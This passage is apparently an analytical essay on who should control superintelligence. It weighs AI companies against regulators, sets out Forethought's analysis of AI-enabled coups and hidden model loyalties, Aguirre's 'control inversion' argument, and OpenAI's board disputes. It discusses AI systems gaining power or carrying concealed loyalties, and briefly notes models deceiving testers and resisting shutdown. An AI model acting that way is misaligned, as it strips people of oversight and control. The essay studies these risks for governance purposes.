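# Who is fit to control superintelligence? The case against AI developers and the case against regulators

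## The two charges and what each must show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, which has started an argument about who is fit to control it. Some people say no company deserves that much power. Others say regulation would make matters worse, because governments understand AI too poorly, or serve the wrong interests too readily, to supervise the companies. Many people hold both views.

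AI companies and governments, meanwhile, tend to pass responsibility to each other. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), the former White House adviser Ben Rhodes complained that AI executives tell the public only government can slow them down, while officials reply that the market will set the pace, and both point to a race with China. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, accepts some of each charge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he worries that AI will soon be too capable for anyone to entrust it fully to either governments or companies.

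### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on building AI that surpasses all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. To convey the scale, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) quotes his view that a competent security official might call this the gravest national security threat in a century.

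AI in late 2026 falls short of that. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks took human testers. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Their judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

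The two dangers at issue are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI that works as intended to do serious harm, for example by designing a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot correct. Loss of control is still a hypothesis, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of about a hundred experts, treats it as serious enough to include. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, is meant to prevent loss of control.

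Concentration of power means that a small group gains power over everyone else and nobody can check that power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it "extreme" only when AI lets a few people acquire the power, they use it to disempower the majority, and the result becomes too entrenched to contest or reverse. A company does not meet this definition just by growing very rich from AI.

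The risk of concentrated power depends heavily on who holds the AI, but the risk of losing control hardly does, because a system that nobody can control is as dangerous in a ministry as in a start-up. Successful alignment could make concentration of power worse, since an obedient AI would serve a tyrant as well as anyone else.

### The charge against developers

People who distrust AI companies may mean that the executives have bad motives, that they answer to nobody, or that they lack the skill to control what they are building. These are separate claims. Amodei distinguishes motive from skill in a remark quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, where he doubts that companies negligent about sexualised images of children would show "either the inclination or the ability" to handle AI systems acting on their own.

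The complaint about motive can concern particular people or the money at stake. The If Anyone Builds It page *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that top AI executives do not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. It relies partly on private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Amodei writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that so much money makes it very hard for a civilisation to impose any restraint. A board can replace an executive it doesn't trust, but the successor will face the same financial temptation. If Anyone Builds It makes roughly this case about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that if he tried to close the company, it and its partner Microsoft would resist and might well replace him.

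Someone could think the executives are decent and still object that they answer to nobody. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei saying that he is uncomfortable with power concentrating in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". Outsiders also depend on the companies for the facts. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, and METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose which findings relied on redacted material, but a reader who doubts those conclusions has no way to test them.

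For now, company leaders answer to boards, courts, customers and staff, so it is an exaggeration to say they answer to nobody. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken these checks, because a leader with loyal AI systems would need fewer people to cooperate. The complaint about accountability is therefore partly a prediction, and a critic has to show why the existing checks would fail as AI improves.

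The technical complaint does not depend on the developers' character. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page from If Anyone Builds It, says that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. To establish that, a critic needs evidence about the methods. A company's record, whether spotless or full of broken promises, can neither prove nor refute it.

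A president with sole command of a superintelligence would face at least as much temptation as a chief executive, and if AI could replace soldiers and officials, he would no longer need their consent. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research group Forethought, lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats both companies and governments as possible holders of extreme power. Unlike companies, democracies have elections and independent courts, but they also have armies.

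A critic who argues only from motive and accountability has given a reason to keep superintelligence away from any single holder, including the state. The technical complaint also applies to a government that tries to build the system itself, but a government, unlike a company, can forbid everyone to build it.

### The charge against regulators

Sceptics about government also treat several separate complaints as one. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* that no level of government has the knowledge, incentives or institutional capacity to regulate AI effectively.

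Three sources describe different gaps in the knowledge needed to regulate AI. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames a failure to recruit, since fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government, as Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A government can improve its recruitment. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of Congress, says people need to learn much more about testing models before anyone can regulate the risk well. Hiring alone won't close that gap, which the companies share. The International Center for Law & Economics goes further and argues that regulators cannot know what AI should become. That seems right, but an official doesn't need to know this to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

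Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He adds that his own company, Anthropic, found that when it wrote fixed safety requirements for future models, trivial items could take up most of the compliance effort while serious risks were missing from the list. So companies also have trouble foreseeing which rules they will need. Their advantage is that they can rewrite a policy faster than a legislature can amend a law, though the same freedom lets them drop a rule that has become inconvenient.

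Officials who know enough may still have bad incentives. Those facing an election soon gain little from preventing harms that will arrive after they leave office. This is a standard theme in the theory of government failure, which concerns state action that leaves matters worse than inaction. Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. A writer for AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that licensing AI could end up protecting established companies from competition. There is some evidence for this concern. *The New Comparative Economics* (Shleifer, 2002) reports a study of the rules for opening a business in 85 countries, which found that heavier rules went with more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not with better products. However, those rules governed business entry in general, and the finding counts more against a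 badly designed licence than against safety testing.

The remaining fear is that officials, even if competent, will abuse their new powers to reward friends, punish critics or take over the technology. The International Center for Law & Economics predicts that politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and with protections against political favouritism.

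### Why ineptitude and abuse need different remedies

An inept regulator needs more state capacity, meaning the staff, money, information and legal powers a government needs to carry out its decisions. An abusive regulator needs narrower powers and somebody able to overrule it. James Madison separated the two problems in Federalist 51 (1788), where he wrote that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself.

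The remedies for incompetence and abuse can work against each other. More staff and better information make an abusive agency more dangerous, and layers of review make an inept one slower. One agency can have both faults, so government incompetence should not reassure people who fear tyranny. Officials who lack the expertise to judge whether a model is safe could still block it to hurt a company they dislike.

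Some proposals try to address both problems. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authority they may need later. Under a Cato Institute (2026) proposal, accredited experts would test models, a private body could update the methods, and a federal agency would have the final say on decisions that might stop a release. Technical expertise doesn't give engineers special authority over every choice about AI, though. As *Regulatory Markets* points out, many of these choices are about values, such as how much economic or political instability to risk for faster innovation.

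### Regulating AI companies and running them

A regulator sets limits on what a company may build or release, while an owner decides what to build. A government can also direct AI development without owning it, by telling private companies what to make and for whom. Arguments about AI often shift between these three roles.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues against leaving a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Even if the companies are unfit, his conclusion that the state should own them needs a further argument that the state would be a safer owner. Arguments against government control can involve the same confusion. *The government has no business in AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that whoever held the presidency could influence which sources and values a government-run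 model favoured. This is a good objection to Ackerman's proposal, but it has little force against an agency that tests private models for a few specified dangers.

In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) rank four ways for a society to control business, from the one that gives officials the least power to the one that gives them the most: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. There are intermediate options, and a society can use several at once, for instance by writing public safety rules and leaving injured people to enforce them in court. A ban on superintelligence would be very severe regulation, but it would not give the government control of an AI system.

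### Comparing real institutions

Regulators and companies will both make mistakes. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for condemning an institution because it falls short of an ideal. His alternative, which Conversable Economist (2021) quotes at length, was to compare the arrangements that are actually available and choose the one likely to come closest to the ideal. Demsetz thought people who skip this comparison tend to assume that an alternative would be better, that improvements require no trade-offs, or that people could be different from how they are.

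Djankov and colleagues model the comparison, starting from the premise that a state strong enough to stop private harm is also strong enough to commit abuses. Here *d* is a society's losses from state abuse, and *f(d)* is the losses from private harm that remain when it accepts that much abuse. Stronger state powers raise *d* and lower *f(d)*, but each further unit of *d* lowers *f(d)* by less. The best arrangement minimises the total, *d + f(d)*. This happens where *f′(d) = −1*, the point at which one more unit of loss from state abuse prevents one unit of loss from private harm. Both kinds of loss remain at that point, so finding some abuse or some private harm doesn't show that a society chose badly.

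They apply this to the United States around 1900. Railways and other large firms had grown powerful enough to overwhelm their opponents in court, sometimes by bribing judges, and regulation became worthwhile. Private harm may still have been greater under regulation than before the railways. That would not prove that the regulators failed, because the fair comparison is with the railway age without regulators.

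AI may make state abuse easier as well. Amodei gives the example of an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders which human soldiers might refuse. So the comparison with the railways doesn't show on its own that governments need more power. The model also involves weighing small changes against each other, as though a society could always adjust the balance later, which would be impossible after a permanent seizure of power or loss of control.

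The relevant alternative to regulators, then, is what companies would do without them, facing competition and able to rewrite their own rules. The alternative to a company is whoever would hold the technology instead, which could be a rival, a government or nobody. Having nobody hold it needs the same scrutiny. *If Anyone Builds It* calls for a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence, and the same governments that sceptics consider unfit to regulate AI would have to enforce it.

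## How a small group could use AI to take power

The holder of a superintelligence would be most dangerous if it no longer needed anyone else's help. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. The report argues that advanced AI could do all of their work for a ruler, or for somebody who wants to become one.

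### Why rulers have needed other people

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of it. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Each soldier's decision to join, resist or stand aside depends on what he expects the others to do, so political scientists model coups as coordination games, according to *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a post by a researcher at EuroSafeAI. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so hardly anyone attempts a coup. The post adds that democracies also rely on professional norms and on many separate officials who can each block an illegal step. These protections work only if a plotter needs many people's help.

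Forethought's argument concerns AI well beyond today's, able to beat the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and to control robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that if such systems ran as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. That efficiency is an assumption, and robots still need to improve a lot. But the argument doesn't depend on the date or require a fully automated army, since a few battalions of obedient machines might be enough.

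People could also lose their leverage without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed people to function. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, institutions that keep people in their jobs lose out to those that don't. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could make governments answer less to their citizens, as oil revenue does in oil states. A general strike would also put little pressure on a government that no longer needed the strikers' work.

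Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. How much this weakens Forethought's argument depends on whether far more capable systems would have the same weaknesses.

### The three risk factors

Forethought's first concern is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. It could arise in an ordinary way, because a head of state is often commander-in-chief and it sounds proper for him to ask that military AI follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. Settling this in advance is hard, because someone must also decide whose reading the robots will follow if a president and a court disagree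 about what the constitution allows.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while really serving one person. Forethought thinks executives at AI companies are the most likely to build in such a loyalty, because they oversee how the systems are made. Researchers have already trained models to deceive their users, but that deception was crude and easy to find, and Forethought thinks it would currently be very hard to corrupt a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier once AI does most of the development work and few people are watching. Detection methods will improve too, so it's unclear whether hidden loyalties will become harder or easier to find. In particular, Forethought worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models.

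A few people might instead have sole use of the most powerful systems. This would be dangerous even if no army or government had automated anything, because those people could out-plan or out-hack everyone else. Rising costs already restrict frontier development to a handful of organisations, and safety rules may narrow access further within them. As models become more dangerous, it makes sense to let fewer employees use them without restrictions, but chief executives and senior officials are well placed to demand exemptions for themselves. Rules meant to prevent widespread misuse can therefore make it easier for a small group to misuse the models.

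These conditions reinforce one another. A company leader whose staff are obedient AI systems has nobody to object when he gives the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty. A president with the best strategic advice in the world could use it to work out how to get loyal systems into the army.

A small group could use AI to take power without robots. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would fill that gap. A president could then enforce neglected laws only against his opponents, or watch far more people than any police force can today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an outcome with no visible coup. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Citizens might see little reason to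 resist, because they would be getting richer every year.

### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought wants to restore some of the protection that would be lost if AI replaced people who could refuse orders. It proposes that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone tamper with an AI system's loyalties. No one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces would buy their systems from several independent suppliers. Outside auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and companies would need security that even their own top executives couldn't bypass.

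Forethought also wants more people to know what the leading AI systems can do, and to be able to use them. It thinks employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties should receive this information even when it is too sensitive to publish. How widely to share the systems themselves depends on what they can do. Forethought would make strategic advice broadly available, but limit military research to a few users under several public bodies. It would give dangerous capabilities to a group between these extremes: sharing them with everyone would arm terrorists, and giving them to one person would make a coup more likely.

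Forethought admits there is a real risk that anyone strong enough to seize power could first remove the safeguards, but replies that some safeguards take more than one party to undo. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. That helps only if the supplier can withstand the consequences of refusing, which the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic have put in doubt. Audits have a similar weakness because they depend on access. Anthropic cooperated when METR assessed its research, but still removed much of the most informative evidence.

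Forethought replies more convincingly that many people who would never plot a coup might still take power if they had an easy opportunity. Safeguards can be useful against these opportunists even if they wouldn't stop a determined conspirator. Forethought also argues that powerful people should want protection now, while none of them knows who will be able to seize power later. This argument will persuade a chief executive who expects to be one of several contenders, but probably not one who expects to win.

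Forethought advises against merging frontier development into a single national project unless other dangers require it. The people running such a project would know more about it than anyone able to check them, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. Forethought concedes that a single project would also end the race between domestic companies, free up money for safety research and make the technology harder to steal. If governments do centralise, it prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation.

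### Whether a company could outgrow its government

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how an AI company might be able to challenge the United States, even though, as 80,000 Hours notes, no company today earns even 1 percent of world output. For the last couple of years, the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability.

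The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a company gets from a given lead. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every *T* months, a company *L* months ahead has systems that can handle tasks 2^(*L/T*) times as long as its rival's can. With a doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's tasks, a four-month lead means tasks twice as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long, and at half a month, 256 times as long. Task length is a crude stand-in for power, but the same arithmetic applies to any measure that grows exponentially.

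In Cotra's scenario, the government eventually has no defence against the leading company's AI except that same AI. If the company sells its systems to the police and the army, those systems might obey its chief executive. If it keeps them to itself, it might use them to rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. She considers this plausible if progress is fast enough, but she is not predicting it.

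Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that a leading project's power would depend on how long the rapid progress lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. This dependence on outsiders looks like the company's weak point, since its data centres stand on some government's territory and use that country's electricity. The company's lead is also temporary, because its rivals' research speeds up too. It has a few months to make its advantage permanent before they catch up. Forethought's coup report lists several ways to do so, including buying up chips, sabotaging rivals and lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Such lobbying is regulatory capture, and it would be far worse than the protection of profits that critics of licensing usually have in mind.

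Keeping several AI companies level with one another would guard against a human takeover, because no company could dominate. Cotra sees two problems with this approach. Nobody knows how to arrange such a balance precisely, and a tighter race gives each company less time to make its systems safe, which makes an AI takeover more likely.

She is also interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model that they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing that training, and a third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements. The sales rule could be dangerous, because the most capable internal model may also be the one best able to help a terrorist. Forethought would not put military capabilities on general sale. Training models to obey the law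 would restrain a company better than it would restrain a government, which can change the law. One reader, Linch, replied that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that nationalisation had its own problems with concentration of power.

### How likely is it?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post written for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem. A reader who gave those two conditions together a 50 percent chance would get about 11.5 percent from these scenarios, and would then have to add whatever risk remains if either condition fails.

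Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in most of that 23 percent. Two routes contribute more than any others: either an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. According to nonplus, this is because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A president doesn't face that obstacle and already commands an army.

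Company leaders are involved in more of the risk than the 8 percent counts, because one of the two largest routes has a company as the president's partner. The figure also assumes that the government would notice a takeover attempt and act in time. If officials are as inept as their critics believe, it should be higher. Weakening the state to prevent tyranny would make it easier for a company to take over, while giving the president stronger powers would increase the risk from the routes that nonplus considers most likely. This is a reason to have AI companies overseen by bodies that the president cannot simply command.

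The author says that the estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no data. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because readers can examine the reason for it.

A larger group of experts is also worried about concentrated power, although they answered a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Out of 24 risks, "power centralization" came fourth for expected severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above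 it all scored 3.49, so the order at the top means little. When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

On average, the survey's participants gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 11 percent if both make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. These figures do not confirm nonplus's 23 percent, because the harm need not involve anyone seizing control. The survey's definition covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power, and financial losses above $100 billion count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the participants were not trained forecasters and may worry more about AI than other experts do. The participants disagreed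 especially sharply about a few risks with no historical record, including power centralization.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that both groups could fail together. Competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

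### Whether such power would corrupt any holder

According to the "One Ring" argument, an AI project powerful enough to dominate the world would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The name comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring offers its bearer immense power and corrupts even those who mean well. OpenAI's founders similarly feared what they called an "AGI dictatorship".

Part of the argument is that if one organisation can overrule everybody else, they all depend on its goodwill, which is a problem of legitimacy even if the organisation never mistreats anyone. The other part is that people behave well partly because others can criticise them, refuse to work with them or stop them, and somebody with overwhelming power is free of those psychological pressures. The prospect of such power also attracts the people who want it most.

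This psychological claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that everyone who held this power would be equally bad. If power corrupts by removing outside pressure, it should corrupt the leaders of a project that answers to courts, a legislature and several allied countries less than it corrupts a chief executive with a compliant board or a president whose party never opposes him. But these checks have to survive the power they are supposed to limit, and Forethought describes how a leader could use AI to dismantle them. No one has ever held power on this scale, so we can learn little from history beyond how ordinary rulers behave.

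The legitimacy objection is harder to avoid, because even a broad coalition of countries would dominate those left out. Real consent and oversight by citizens would make this less objectionable.

Defenders of a single project reply that it may be the least bad option. If advanced AI made weapons of mass destruction cheap and defence against them difficult, somebody would need the power to stop others from building them. It may also be easier to keep safety standards high in one project than in ten. The One Ring argument doesn't refute this, but it does show that a single project has a serious drawback, which the people proposing to run it are likely to underrate because few of them will imagine themselves abusing the power.

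There is little reason to count on the bolder defence that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would think carefully about morality and end up doing good. Nothing would force him to reflect, and nobody could correct him if he reflected badly. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power would probably leave fewer value systems among those who shape the future. When several groups hold power, people who care about different things can strike bargains that leave each of them better off, but a sole ruler has nobody to bargain with. The essay grants that moral diversity also has disadvantages.

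### Whether anyone would hold the power at all

Most of these arguments assume that the AI does what its holder wants, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks that a superintelligence would not. In what he calls "control inversion", the system gradually absorbs power from the people who built it, so the winner of the race ends up with very little power. He argues that people would have meaningful control only if they could understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down.

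Aguirre argues that people could not control a superintelligence, because they would be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Even a friendly superintelligence would work too quickly for anyone to follow. He compares its owner to a chief executive whose staff do fifty days of work for each day of hers. By the time she has read a report and made a decision, the situation has changed, so she ends up delegating almost everything, however loyal her staff are. Competition also encourages people to hand over decisions, because a company or an army that waits for human approval will fall behind one that doesn't. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, built with great care and extended gradually, might remain controllable, but he thinks developers would have to reverse most of their current practices to build them.

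The comparison with the chief executive is weaker than it seems, because a dictator might get what he wanted from an AI he couldn't follow, as long as its goals continued to match his. Shareholders likewise collect dividends even though most don't know what their companies did last week. The dictator would need alignment to hold in systems that nobody can supervise closely. Current models have sometimes deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, which is concerning, but they are much weaker than a superintelligence, and researchers may yet find better methods. Aguirre has given good reasons to doubt that control would last, but he has not shown that lasting control is impossible.

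AI could become good enough to help with a coup well before it becomes too powerful to control. Forethought concludes that a coup relying on AI systems with hidden goals might well succeed until the systems took power for themselves. In that case, control inversion would shorten the dictator's rule but not prevent it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* also casts doubt on whether the first people to gain concentrated influence through AI would keep it, since controlling a frontier company would be very useful to a rogue AI.

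### What the two arguments imply for policy

Both arguments count against trusting any one person or group with superintelligence, but they can't both describe the same outcome. In the One Ring comparison, power corrupts a person who stays in charge, but if Aguirre is right, nobody would stay in charge for long.

The two arguments also lead to different policies. If the main danger is a corrupted ruler, several projects that watch one another are safer than one, and it matters a great deal who runs them. If the main danger is loss of control, more projects mean more systems that nobody can control, and the sensible policy is to prevent anyone from building one until they can show that it will stay under control. In the race with China, someone who fears that the wrong person will control superintelligence has a motive to build it first, whereas on Aguirre's account the winner would not control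 it either.

Nobody knows whether a takeover by AI or by a small group using it is the greater danger, so policies that reduce both deserve priority, and there are quite a few. Davidson, quoted in the EuroSafeAI post, observes that the two threats have nearly the same structure: superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. An audit that looks for hidden loyalties to a chief executive may also find goals that nobody intended, and limits on autonomous weapons make either kind of takeover harder. *New 80k problem profile* mentions a complaint that the distinction hardly matters, because most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power and most of the future's value would be lost either way. That is largely right about audits and weapons, but the distinction matters when deciding how widely to share powerful models. Each additional group with access makes a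 coup harder while also adding another place where somebody could lose control of the AI.

A ban on superintelligence would do more to prevent loss of control than to prevent coups. Loyal AI soldiers would not have to be superintelligent to replace human ones, so a president could order them to seize power without violating the ban.

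## OpenAI's disputes over who should control AGI

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep any one person or company from owning AGI, and they soon fell out over which of them would control it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

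Altman's first plans still left the big decisions to a few people. In June 2015 he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and that five people should decide what this meant in unclear cases. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. By November he preferred a nonprofit board. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

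### The 2017 negotiations

By early 2017 the founders had realised that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In July, co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk a plan for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, add a for-profit business in 2018 and at some point become a government project, with question marks in place of a date.

Musk agreed about the business, but he wanted to run it. He asked for a majority of the shares and the chief executive's post, and in September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four of the first seven directors. He wrote that this would "unequivocally" give him initial control, but not for long, because his share of the votes would fall from 57 percent to 25 percent as the board grew to perhaps 16 members. Under the same proposal, however, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member.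 Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked new members and preserved his majority.

On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, despite saying he hated the job. Musk had assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an AGI dictatorship, and they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

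They had doubts about Altman as well. They didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, since his reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said Brockman and Sutskever could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. He left in February 2018, after trying to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

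These emails warrant a little caution because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and did so to embarrass Musk. OpenAI has itself accused Musk of cherry-picking passages from Brockman's private journal. But the doubts about Altman and the confession about money do not help OpenAI's case, so they are easier to believe.

The founders' distrust of one another doesn't show that any of them was wicked. Brockman and Sutskever accepted that Musk might sincerely not want to rule the world, but they refused his terms because nothing would hold him to that. In this instance the check on Musk worked because he needed their agreement, and they withheld it even though they thought he gave them their best chance of success.

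### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI still needed the money, so in March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In a 2022 text message that OpenAI published with the emails, one of its leaders wrote that this arrangement preserved a way to "give the AGI to humanity" and let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it.

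On paper, OpenAI's board was an unusually strong safeguard. Its directors had a duty to the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and most of them owned no shares. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars.

But the board had little besides its legal powers. It learned about the company's work largely from the chief executive it was supervising. The employees knew how to build the models, and Microsoft provided the computers. If the board fell out with all of them at once, it would control a company that could do very little.

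### The board's dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples at the time. The following year Helen Toner, another of the four, said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund and given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

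More than 700 of about 770 employees sided with Altman and signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Many employees had a financial stake in the outcome, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days.

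Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that these three were the directors focused on AGI safety. The new board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

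The old board handled the dismissal badly. Employees who heard no reasons for the dismissal had little cause to support it, and a fuller explanation on the first day might have won some of them over. But a safeguard against a powerful chief executive has to work even when he is popular and his staff stand to lose a lot of money if he is removed, because that will usually be the situation at a successful AI company.

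Musk's remark about the ability to leave was half right. That ability was the greatest power anyone at OpenAI had in 2023, but the staff used it to restore the chief executive, by threatening to quit. In Forethought's account of coups, a leader's dependence on other people protects everyone else because those people can refuse to help him. OpenAI's staff instead refused to work for the board that was supposed to restrain the chief executive.

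If AI systems did most of OpenAI's work, the outcome of a similar dispute would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. A board might do better than it did in 2023, but only if somebody had made sure beforehand that the systems would obey the board over the chief executive.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

A year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that former employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to block the plan. According to Fortune, the group of more than 30, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned that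 the change would remove key safeguards.

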